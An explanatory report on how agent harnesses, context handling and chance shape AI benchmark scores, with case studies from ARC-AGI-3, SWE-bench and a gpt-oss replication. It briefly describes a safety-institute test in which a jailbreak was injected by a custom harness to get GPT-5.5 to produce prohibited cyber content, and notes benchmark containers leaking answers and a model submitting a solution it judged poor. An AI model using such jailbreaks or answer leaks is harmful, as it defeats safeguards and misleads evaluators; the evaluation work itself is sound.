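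No harness led consistently. On the 45 hard tasks, each harness came first on two models, and two of them tied on the seventh. Averaged over the seven models, the largest difference between two harnesses was 1.5 points, and the data were consistent with no difference at all. The larger task set gave these differences, in points:

| Model | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code minus OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode |
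|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 | +2.9* | +4.7* |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 | +7.9* | +9.2* |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.6 | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +2.0 | +1.8 | −0.3 |

An asterisk marks a difference whose 90% confidence interval extends beyond 5 points in either direction. The intervals for the other eight differences stay within 5 points of zero. Claude Code sends the most text with each step and mini-SWE-agent sends the least, but their scores differed by only 0.2 points on average across the four models.

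On the hard tasks, changing the harness switched the outcome between pass and fail for a median of 13% of tasks, as did rerunning the same harness. Changing the model switched 26%. The models also tended to edit the same files in every harness. Liu and Han measured the overlap on a scale where 1 means identical sets of files, and got 0.80 for two runs of the same harness, 0.79 for two different harnesses and 0.74 for two different models.

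Some pairings of model and harness were exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, apparently because of a limit on the length of a single response. Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a response reached the limit. OpenCode did not, and 34 attempts ended at the limit, 33 of which failed. In a later check with a higher limit, the model passed 99 of 146 attempts in OpenCode, up from 86. The increase supports this explanation but could be due to chance.

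With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, an average lead of 14 percentage points for OpenCode. On the larger task set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart with the same model. A correction factor for OpenCode would be useless because the size and direction of its effect depend on the model and the tasks.

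The harness had a more consistent effect on cost, although that too depended on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, but Claude Code's pass rate was not detectably higher. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. If the developer caps tokens or spending, a harness that uses more per step reaches the cap sooner, which can affect its score.

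### Why the experiments disagree

Chance explains some of the smaller gaps. Liu and Han cite a study in which scores from ten runs of an unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points, yet most harness comparisons rely on one run of each combination. Chance probably also explains much of the small difference between models in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. In Liu and Han's reruns, 6% to 13% of outcomes changed. At those rates, chance alone would give an average MV of roughly 1 to 2 squared points in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, compared with the 2.37 observed. This makes the ratio of 7.8 and several of the ranking reversals less reliable. It has little effect on the main result, that all three models scored at least 8.5 points higher in the full harness than in the minimal one.

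Gaps as large as HAL's need another explanation, such as a badly connected harness. In *Claw-SWE-bench*, another comparison that Liu and Han cite, a harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. It also reports a spread of 27.4 points between five harnesses, and some of that spread must reflect how well the researchers connected each one. An outsider who connects a public harness to a benchmark may also connect it badly, and may then mistake a fault in the adapter for an exaggerated claim by the developer.

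Models can also depend on the tools they trained with. Liu and Han cite research in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points in another, while the versions without that fine-tuning varied far less. A developer's private harness may well resemble the one used in training, in which case the model could score lower in an outsider's substitute. But a developer's own harness doesn't always help. Claude Code gave Claude Opus 5.5 no advantage on the hard tasks and an advantage of about 2 points on the others. For the older Claude Opus 5, removing Claude Code's file-editing tools or its command line changed the number of hard tasks solved by at most one.

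Losing earlier context probably hurts a model more on some tasks than on others. When mini-SWE-agent ran Qwen3.8-27B on the hard tasks, 11 of 45 attempts ended because the conversation outgrew the model's context window. This made little difference to the score, since the other harnesses failed most of the same tasks. In code repair, the files also preserve the work, so a model that has lost part of the conversation can reread them. In an unfamiliar game without instructions, everything the model has learned about the rules is in its reasoning and notes, so it has to start again if the harness discards them.

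The small differences that Liu and Han found may therefore not extend far beyond coding. They also tested spreadsheet editing, where no two harnesses differed by more than 2 points, and data analysis, where the harnesses' ranking changed between the first and second runs, but they used only one model for both tasks. Even within coding, their result covers only three mature products, not a stripped-down harness or one that a developer has tuned for a particular benchmark.

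*Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of other long tasks that they also cite, shows a similar pattern. Scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model fixed, and by 16.8 points across twelve models with the harness fixed. This is evidence against the harness being the bigger factor in general, although the twelve models may be less similar in ability than the Binding Constraint Thesis requires. Most of those results also come from single runs.

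### ARC-AGI-3: the same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

The best-documented large gap comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games in which a model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The model reads a text description of each screen. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who completed the same levels. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that built the benchmark, publishes a public set of games and uses a "Semi-Private" set for official scores. It sends the Semi-Private games only to companies that agree not to retain them.

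In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's official score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%, compared with 0.4% for the older GPT-5.5. Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had beaten commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to two ways the official harness handled memory.

The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Suppose Sol worked out on its twelfth move that stepping on a certain tile rotates a wall. On the thirteenth, it could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind the discovery, so it had to interpret the game again. The harness also used *rolling truncation*, which deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model lost the record of its early moves as well.

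OpenAI built its own version of the harness and changed both settings. It turned on *retained reasoning*, which keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation from one move to the next, and *compaction*, which replaces older material when the conversation grows too long with a summary that can preserve what the model has learned. Both are general features of OpenAI's API, and the company uses them in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex. With both on, Sol scored 38.3% and produced about one-sixth as many output tokens.

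However, the 7.8% and 38.3% scores come from different task sets. OpenAI ran its version on the public games, where Sol had scored 13.3% with the official harness. The settings therefore added 25 points and nearly tripled the score, as OpenAI's title indicates. A reader who compared 38.3% with the official 7.8% would overstate the gain as 30.5 points, an almost fivefold increase.

Readers also can't convert scores between the public and Semi-Private sets. ARC Prize expects higher scores on the Semi-Private set because the public games are harder, but Sol scored lower on the Semi-Private set. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's official 30.2%, but the two scores come from different task sets and harnesses as well as different models.

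#### Two runs of GPT-6 Astra

In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the Semi-Private set in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a *Standard* harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The *Provider Adapter* harness uses the developer's own features for managing context, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize published the score and cost at each level of reasoning effort:

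| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

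The familiar scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results from each harness, but the Standard harness got its score at maximum effort and the Provider Adapter at high effort. The gap is 35.9 points when both use maximum effort and 45.1 when both use high effort. Changing the effort level moved the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness and by about 3 in the Provider Adapter, where every score was above 96% and there was little room for a larger effect.

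At maximum effort, the higher-scoring Provider Adapter run also cost about a third less than the Standard run. Among the games, including public ones, that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort level, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster.

Each score comes from a single run because, under its testing policy, ARC Prize doesn't average over several. Random variation may therefore explain why Astra did worse with low effort than with none in the Standard harness. The same policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but every cost in the table is higher. Either ARC Prize made an exception or the listed costs cover more than the policy counts as a run.

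#### Corrections and later scores

News reports soon compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but the two models had used different harnesses. The technology site TNW also published this comparison, then corrected it in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, had given Astra's score as 66% in a post, but ARC Prize's published table lists 62.7%.

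OpenAI's own figure also changed. A draft of the launch announcement, sent to journalists in advance, gave 98.6%, which matches the Provider Adapter score at maximum effort. The published version gave 99.99%, according to TNW, slightly above ARC Prize's 99.9%. TNW also reports Fortune's finding that OpenAI altered five other figures after publication, including GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the browser-vulnerability test, which OpenAI said it might change back. Because figures can change like this, it helps to save a dated copy of a launch page when making an inventory of it.

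ARC Prize's *Results*, which covers models released up to late November 2026, lists Sol's 7.78% in the same column as GPT-6's 99.95%. Reading that column as one series repeats the mistake that TNW corrected. *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report (Faisal, 2026), gives scores in both harnesses for two newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the Standard harness and 100% in the Provider Adapter, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. The higher score for each model agrees with *Results*.

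The choice of harness also affects which model ranks first. According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the Standard harness with 81.2%, 10.9 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra and 31 points ahead of the third model. In ARC Prize's list, GPT-6.2 leads with 100%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 97.7% and Gemini 4 Argon with 97.5%, a gap of 2.5 points between first and third.

#### Which figure should count?

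ARC Prize originally barred custom harnesses from its official leaderboard. The Decoder reported when the benchmark came out that the foundation wanted to measure the model's general intelligence, not the ingenuity of people who built software for the test. The foundation had evidence that harnesses can make scores misleading. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

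OpenAI argues that retained reasoning and compaction are not software of that kind. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and sells them that way, so if a harness deletes that reasoning, it tests the models under conditions customers don't normally face. OpenAI recommends comparing models with settings that match real use.

Chollet accepted much of this in a reply to OpenAI quoted by The Decoder. He still ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark", but allowed general API settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It still prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies because the interface is the same for everyone. It also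 believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

Each side is right about a different claim. The 99.9% figure is relevant to what a customer can get from Astra with documented features, at least on these games, while the 62.7% figure is relevant to how models perform when they have to manage with the same few notes. The Standard harness gives every model the same interface, but it may be a greater handicap for a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning. The Provider Adapter removes that handicap but lets each company's context-management software contribute to the score.

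OpenAI could diagnose Sol's low score because ARC Prize's harness is open source and its records of play are public. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to find the cause. A developer has much less reason to investigate a private harness that gives its model a good score, and outsiders can't investigate it without access.

### How much to allow for an unknown harness

These experiments don't yield a probability distribution for the effect of an unknown harness, since nobody has drawn a representative sample of harnesses, models and tasks. They do support a rough allowance, taken from the range of published gaps:

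| Situation | Gap the harness could plausibly cause |
|---|---|
| Code repair, with a mature general-purpose harness on both sides | Up to about 5 points |
| One harness has extra checks, retries or tuning for the model, or handles a limit differently | About 8 to 16 points |
| Long tasks in which one harness may discard what the model has learned, or a harness that is poorly connected or unsuited to the task | 25 points or more |

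An unknown harness matters most when the model has to remember what it learned many steps earlier and an outsider doesn't know what the harness preserves. Before choosing a row, the outsider should try to find out whether the harness kept the model's reasoning between steps, what it did when the context or a response reached its limit, and whether the model was trained with the same tools. If the benchmark's answers are online, the first thing to check is whether the model had internet access, because no allowance can correct for a model that looked them up.

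An outside replication of a capability score will tend to come out lower than the reported score, because the developer has an incentive to tune its harness. To check a safety claim, a reader can add the allowance to the reported score and compare the sum with the danger threshold. If the score is 20% and the threshold is 30%, the claim would hold with the allowance in the first row but not with the one in the third.

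Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 belongs in the third row, because the tasks are long and the harness is unknown. Given that row's allowance, a replication at 68% would be no evidence that OpenAI had overstated its result. The allowance is about ten times Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5. Even if OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness as Astra, part of Astra's lead over Sol could exist because that harness suits Astra better.

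## Rerunning the test: choosing a harness or rebuilding a missing one

OpenAI did not publish the harness behind Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, so an outsider who repeats the test has to supply one. Depending on the claim being tested, the best choice could be OpenAI's public product, a standard open harness, or a reconstruction of the private one.

### Matching the harness to the claim

In its May 2026 guidance for outside evaluators, OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim and recommends a harness for each. The table's last column adds the main limit of each kind of result.

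| Claim | Recommended harness | What the result can't show |
|---|---|---|
| A model can do a task under strong elicitation | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would reasonably use | That the model could do no better |
| One model outperforms another | The same tasks, grader and budget, in a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance | How well each model does in the harness that suits it best |
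| Safeguards withstand an attack | The strongest credible attack by a particular kind of adversary, within a stated budget | That the safeguards would stop an adversary with more skill or money |

A low score in the strongest available setup doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, because someone may later build a better setup. OpenAI therefore wants evaluators to call a result a lower bound if performance was still improving at the largest budget they could test. It also recommends reporting the expected cost per success. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost is c/p. At $50 per attempt and a 5% success rate, that is $1,000, which many attackers could afford.

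OpenAI suggests Codex CLI, its open-source harness, as a possible shared setup for comparing coding models. That choice may favour OpenAI's models. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi et al., 2026) found that GPT models tend to edit files with a command called `apply_patch`, which Codex provides. xAI's Grok 4.20 did poorly with a single tool for viewing and editing files, and better with separate tools. Running every model in several harnesses reduces this bias, provided the evaluator picks the harnesses before seeing any results.

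For safeguards, OpenAI gives the example of the UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-5.5. The testers found a jailbreak, then used Codex to build a harness that inserted it into each exchange and preserved it over many turns. With this harness, they got the model to produce prohibited content across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. If the testers had only typed requests by hand, their results would have supported a narrower claim about resistance to simple prompting.

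A launch table can mix the first two kinds of claim. Astra's 72.6% is its highest score at any effort level, so it belongs under strong elicitation, but the table also compares it with Claude Opus 5. An outsider would need a strong setup to check Astra's score, and would need to run both models in the same setup to check its lead.

### The developer's product or a standard harness

The developer's own product is the obvious first choice of harness, because customers use it and the developer has tuned it for its own models. OpenAI asks capability evaluators to run its models in Codex at least once as a baseline.

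METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) examines whether the two products do better than the general harnesses METR usually uses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. When it resampled the results many times, Claude Code did better than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex did better than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

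One reason may be that these products are designed to be used with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work by offering to do more, although there was no user to respond. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR also checked whether Claude Code had run short of tokens, but quadrupling the budget to 32 million barely changed the preliminary estimate. METR tested only two models and did not try the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had specialized for Codex. OpenAI cites a different outcome on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, where switching to Claude Code changed both the score and the cost.

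A standard open harness takes less work to set up, and anyone can inspect it. The SWE-bench team (2025) tested the GPT-5 models in mini-SWE-agent and published a command that repeats the GPT-5-mini run for about $18. But a model can score well below the developer's figure in a minimal harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, lists three SWE-bench Verified scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent, 63.2% in SWE-agent with extra tools, and 63.7% in Anthropic's own harness. SWE-agent with extra tools came within half a point of Anthropic's harness, and that gap may be due to the 11 tasks Anthropic left out of its run. Counting those tasks as failures would lower Anthropic's score to 62.3%.

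With newer models the handicap may be smaller. In Liu and Han's experiment, mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code scored about the same on average.

### One open harness against 66 published scores

Gupta and colleagues at Amazon Web Services tried to match developers' scores with a single open harness, Simple Strands Agent, which runs the same basic loop for every model. The harness returns the exit code and any errors to the model after each command, and the exact changes after each edit. If the output is too long, the harness cuts the middle to keep the test results at the end.

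The researchers then adapted the tools and prompts to each family of models. They told Claude models to aim for 50 or more tool calls, an idea from Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given the same instruction, Gemini and Grok often made empty calls until they reached the target, so the researchers told them instead to use tools as much as possible.

They ran each model five times on each benchmark. Across four coding benchmarks, their scores matched or beat 61 of 66 published scores. They counted a match when the published score fell within their 95% confidence interval. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%, the same as Anthropic's figure, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.8% against Google's 80.6%. Six of the 66 scores came from DataCurve, which maintains one of the benchmarks, rather than from the models' developers.

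The results on SWE-bench Pro are harder to interpret. Its public containers present each project as it stood before the fix, but they also hold later versions of the code, including the fix itself. A model can find the answer with an ordinary version-control command, even without internet access. Gupta and colleagues removed the later history and ran the models again:

| Model | Published | With later history | Without it |
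|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 57.5% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 44.3% | 57.8% | 43.4% |

All three models appear to beat their developers' claims when the history is left in place, but fall 1 to 3 points below them when it is removed. An outsider who doesn't know whether the developer had removed the history can't tell which comparison is right. The published Qwen score is much closer to the result without the history, which suggests that its developer's runs gained little from the leak.

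Four of the five published scores that the harness failed to reach are also on SWE-bench Pro, and Gupta and colleagues point to the leak when discussing these results. But the leak tended to raise their own scores, so it could explain a shortfall only if it had raised the developers' scores even more.

### Rebuilding a harness for gpt-oss-20b

A standard harness sometimes produces a score so far below the published one that the published score looks doubtful. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the larger model 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified, but the same model scored 26% on the benchmark's public leaderboard.

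The model card does little to explain the difference. It describes a terminal tool "similar to the Codex CLI" and a tool for running Python, and OpenAI published basic reference harnesses for the tools it taught the models to use. But the card omits the definitions of the coding tools and the harness that ran SWE-bench. It also reports scores "with tools" on AIME, a mathematics competition, without specifying which tools the models had. At medium reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b scored 72.1% on AIME 2025 without tools and 90.4% with them.

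*In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) set out to match the published scores of the smaller gpt-oss model. Mavrin found the first clue in the public logs of gpt-oss-120b, which had called `apply_patch` 860 times although the harness defined no such tool. Mavrin concluded that the model had learned the tool in training rather than hallucinated it. When Mavrin added the Codex version of `apply_patch`, the problem disappeared.

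Mavrin then searched for other tools that the model might have learned:

1. From the logs, Mavrin extracted 5,683 records that linked a piece of the model's reasoning to the tool it called.
2. Mavrin gave the model 651 pieces of reasoning without defining any tools, and recorded what it tried to call. The most common calls were `container.exec`, which runs a command (4.8%), `repo_browser.print_tree`, which lists files (3.4%), and `repo_browser.apply_patch` (1.2%).
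3. Prompts written for each group of tools then showed which arguments the model supplied.
4. Mavrin defined the tools and measured how much more often the model called them.
5. In 160 trials, Mavrin asked the model to list the `repo_browser` tools, and compared its answers with the calls it had made in earlier steps.
6. In another 405 trials, Mavrin told the model to call each tool by name, to establish the usual format of a call.
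7. Finally, Mavrin asked it to describe each tool's arguments and discarded any that never appeared in a real call.

The model's own descriptions were unreliable. It named more than 170 `repo_browser` tools, most of which it had made up. Mavrin accepted a tool only if the model had also called it when nothing in the prompt defined it. Some of the results:

| Tool | Answers that mentioned it | Calls without a definition | Mavrin's verdict |
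|---|---|---|---|
| `print_tree` | 28.1% | 101 | Real |
| `search` | 34.4% | 11 | Real |
| `apply_patch` | 2.5% | 8 | Real |
| `open_file` | 44.4% | 3 | Real |
| `read_file` | 25.0% | 1 | Probably another name for `open_file` |
| `delete_file` | 8.8% | 0 | Invented |
| `write_file` | 7.5% | 0 | Invented |

The model mentioned `delete_file` more often than `apply_patch` but never called it. For `open_file` the evidence is thin, with 3 calls in 1,201 samples.

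OpenAI's documentation puts the tool definitions in the developer message, which carries the instructions for a task, but the model didn't call the tools reliably until Mavrin moved the definitions to the system message. The model then called `print_tree` in 98.6% of trials, compared with 29.4% when the prompt had no definition. This increase is weak evidence that the tool was part of training, because a model that has learned to use tools will probably also call an unfamiliar one once a harness defines it. Mavrin reports no comparison with made-up tools.

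The other change was to the message format. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models on the Harmony format, which uses special markers to separate messages and sends reasoning, tool calls and final answers through different channels. Most software converts these messages to the more common Chat Completions format, which can distort them. *ReCUBE* (2026), a coding benchmark, reports, for example, that gpt-oss-20b made about 25 format errors per task in the standard mini-SWE-agent. Mavrin's new harness, built on mini-SWE-agent, reads and writes Harmony directly and lets the model retry a malformed call up to ten times.

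The scores came out very close to OpenAI's:

| Test | OpenAI | Mavrin |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high reasoning effort | 60.7% | 60.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium reasoning effort | 53.2% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025 with tools, medium reasoning effort | 90.4% | 91.7% |

Mavrin calls this the first independent reproduction of the scores, though in the terms used here it is a replication.

### How much the match proves

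In Gupta and colleagues' harness, which has its own tools and prompts, gpt-oss-20b averaged 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified over five runs. That is enough to answer the suspicion that OpenAI had published a score the model couldn't achieve. It doesn't show that OpenAI used the same tools or retry rules, because many different harnesses can produce the same score.

The agreement to within a few tenths of a point is also partly luck. According to the model card, OpenAI ran SWE-bench Verified on a fixed subset of 477 tasks, while Mavrin used all 500. OpenAI's 60.7% is about 290 tasks solved, so the model's score on the full set could have been anywhere from 58% to 63%, depending on how it did on the other 23. Mavrin's result falls inside that range, so the replication still supports the claim, but less precisely than the table suggests.

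The retry rule for long attempts could matter more. At high effort the model often writes so much that it fills its context window of about 131,000 tokens, which ends the attempt. Mavrin restarted such attempts until the model produced a final message, regardless of whether the answer was right. This differs from picking the best of several answers, but it gives the model another chance at tasks that a strict single attempt would count as failures. Mavrin doesn't report how many tasks needed a restart. If 25 of the 302 solved tasks needed one, the score without the rule would be 55.4%. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it handled such cases.

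Two other results make the rule less worrying. Mavrin applied it only at high effort, and the medium-effort score matched without it. Gupta and colleagues counted every failed attempt against the model, including those caused by their own equipment, and still got 59.8%.

Mavrin worked alone and knew the target scores. Someone who adjusts a harness until its score agrees with a published number will find a match more often than the evidence warrants. Mavrin doesn't report how many versions of the harness went through the full benchmark, whether the model had internet access during the coding tasks, or which tools it had on AIME. The paper criticizes OpenAI for that last omission. However, the code is public, and one harness would be unlikely to match three scores by accident.

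Mavrin's claim about the cause of the original gap is less secure than the scores. The paper's main table compares 60.7% for gpt-oss-20b with a leaderboard score of 26%, but according to a footnote, the 26% belongs to gpt-oss-120b. Mavrin reasonably assumes that the smaller model would do no better, but nobody measured its gap. Mavrin also didn't test the new tools and the new message format separately, so the gain from each is unknown. Gupta and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence for the larger model, which scored 64.6% in their harness, slightly above OpenAI's 62.4%. Its 26% on the leaderboard was therefore not due to the model itself.

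Their configuration files list an ordinary OpenAI-style API client for both gpt-oss models. If the client used a converted format, conversion isn't necessarily harmful when the harness does it well, and the missing tools may have been the bigger problem.

### When the weights are closed

Mavrin's method depends on having the weights. Anyone can download gpt-oss-20b, send it any text, including a prompt in its native format with no tools defined, and read everything it writes. The developer can't change or withdraw the downloaded copy. The model is also small enough to run on a single machine, so thousands of trial calls cost little.

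With a closed model, the developer's server assembles the final prompt from the parts the user sends. The server may hide the model's reasoning, and it may block or rewrite a call to a tool the user hasn't defined. An outsider can still send a request without tools and see whether the model tries to call one, but a lack of tool calls would be weak evidence that it didn't try.

Observation and documentation can replace some of this. Gupta and colleagues took the format of `apply_patch` from OpenAI's public prompting guide and studied the errors in their transcripts. About 44% of Grok 4.2's attempts to write a file failed, because the model kept trying to save scratch files outside the permitted folder or overwrite existing files with a tool that could only create new ones. Anyone who reads the transcripts can spot such a mismatch without access to the model's weights.

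On coding tasks, this approach worked about as well for closed models as for open ones. Of the five published scores that Gupta and colleagues failed to reach, four were for open-weight Qwen models and one was for a closed model, GPT-5.2-codex. On Deep-SWE, a set of larger repairs, GPT-6 Astra scored 77.7% in their harness, compared with OpenAI's 74.1%. The approach is less certain to work on other kinds of task. Reading and editing files works much the same way everywhere, but the memory features that raised scores on ARC-AGI-3 run on the developer's servers. Outsiders can't rebuild those features and can use them only if the developer sells them.

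### Open versions of AlphaEvolve

Some developers withhold an entire system, not just a test harness. Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve in papers but did not release the code. The system uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly, scores each version automatically, and builds on the best ones.

*OpenEvolve* (2025) presents an open version of AlphaEvolve, which appeared soon after Google's announcement of the original. Its developer tested it on a geometry problem from the AlphaEvolve paper. The task is to pack 26 circles of any size into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve had reached 2.635. OpenEvolve started from a simple ring of circles with a sum of about 1.87, improved it to 2.18 by the tenth generation and 2.32 by the hundredth, and finally reached 2.634, within 0.04% of the published result.

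When the system's progress stalled, the developer started a second phase with a larger population of programs and a new prompt that suggested optimization techniques. The system then wrote a program that found the final packing by calling a standard numerical solver from SciPy, a Python library. The prompt may have supplied the decisive idea. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which builds on OpenEvolve, Google's second AlphaEvolve paper shows that advice in the prompt can strongly affect the result.

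How well OpenEvolve matched AlphaEvolve therefore depends on the claim being tested. Anyone with the coordinates can confirm without AlphaEvolve that a packing with radii totalling 2.635 exists, by adding up the radii and checking for overlaps. OpenEvolve also supports the claim that a system of this design can find such a packing, though a person intervened halfway through. The reconstruction fell 0.001 short, which can equal the entire improvement on problems where people compete over the last decimal place.

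A reconstruction can't replace the original in a comparison. For *CodeEvolve* (2025), a later system of the same kind, the researchers ran OpenEvolve and another open system themselves, with matched settings and budgets, but had to rely on Google's reported numbers for AlphaEvolve. Any difference between CodeEvolve's results and AlphaEvolve's could therefore come from the models, the prompts or the amount of computing.

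### Finding faults in a substitute harness

An outsider who gets a low score should suspect the new harness first. The cases above suggest several checks:

- *Repeat a known result.* Before testing a disputed claim, run a model whose score in the same public harness is already available. If that score doesn't come out right, the fault is probably in the installation.
- *Count rejected tool calls.* Many calls to an undefined tool, or many format errors, suggest that the model learned a different interface.
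- *Read the failures.* METR looked at tasks on which the product harnesses did much worse than its own. In some of them, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.
- *Look at how attempts ended.* Context overflows, time limits and server errors all count as failures, but they reveal little about the model's ability.
- *Check the computer.* On Terminal-Bench 2, Gupta and colleagues gained roughly 5 to 10 points by removing the limits on memory and time. Running several tasks on one machine slowed their downloads, which used up the time allowed for each task.
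- *Search the container for answers.* This check can lower the score, as it did on SWE-bench Pro.

Most of these checks raise the score when they find a problem, so an outsider who keeps looking until their score matches the developer's will bias the result. A safer procedure is to make all the repairs on a small set of practice tasks, record each change, and then run the remaining tasks once without changing the harness again.

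## Deciding whether a second result confirms the first

The outsider's score from that final run will rarely be identical to the developer's. A small gap may be due to chance, and so may a close match. Mavrin's replication of the gpt-oss-20b scores got 60.4% on SWE-bench Verified against OpenAI's 60.7%, so it is a good case for working out how much a close match proves.

### How far two scores can differ by chance

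Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar tasks. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on the whole pool. If the model solves a share p of n tasks, then:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 60.4% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.604 × 0.396/500) = 0.0219, or about 2.2 points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.3 points, either side of the score, which is 56.1% to 64.7%. Mavrin reports almost the same interval, 56.2% to 64.8%, from a bootstrap, which recalculates the score on many random resamples of the results.

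OpenAI's score has an error of its own. If the two runs are independent, their errors combine:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

For two runs of about this size, the standard error of the difference is 3.1 points, so the scores could differ by about 6 points even if the two setups were equally good. Although the scores here are only 0.3 points apart, the 95% interval for the real difference runs from about −6.4 to +5.8 points, so Mavrin's harness could be several points better or worse than OpenAI's.

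This calculation is too cautious in one respect. Both runs used nearly the same tasks, so luck in the choice of tasks mostly cancels out, leaving the variation between one attempt and the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured that variation by running three open-weight models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, repeating each combination ten times without changes on all 500 tasks. The best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the combination. The standard deviation of a score ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At the median, two unchanged runs will usually differ by less than 1.96 × √2 × 1.5, or about 4.2 points.

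Tiny differences early in an attempt can decide its outcome. In two runs, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a problem in Django, a web framework, then phrased the next sentence differently. It went on to search a single file in one run and a whole folder in the other, and solved the problem only in the run where it searched the folder. Rounding errors and the way a server groups requests cause small differences even at a temperature of zero, the setting used here, which should in theory make a model's output repeatable.

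About 15.7σ²/δ² runs per setup give an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of δ points at the usual 5% significance level, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If σ is 1.5, a 2-point gap takes 9 runs per setup and a 1-point gap takes 36, as Bjarnason and colleagues also report. One run of each model is therefore too few to support a 1-point lead in a launch table.

### Repeated attempts on a short test

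AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so developers usually ask each one several times. Mavrin's score of 91.7% can't come from a single attempt at each question, because 27 correct answers make 90% and 28 make 93.3%. Mavrin doesn't report the number of attempts. If there were eight, the model gave 240 answers, and the formula gives a standard error of 1.8 points with n = 240, compared with 5.0 points with n = 30.

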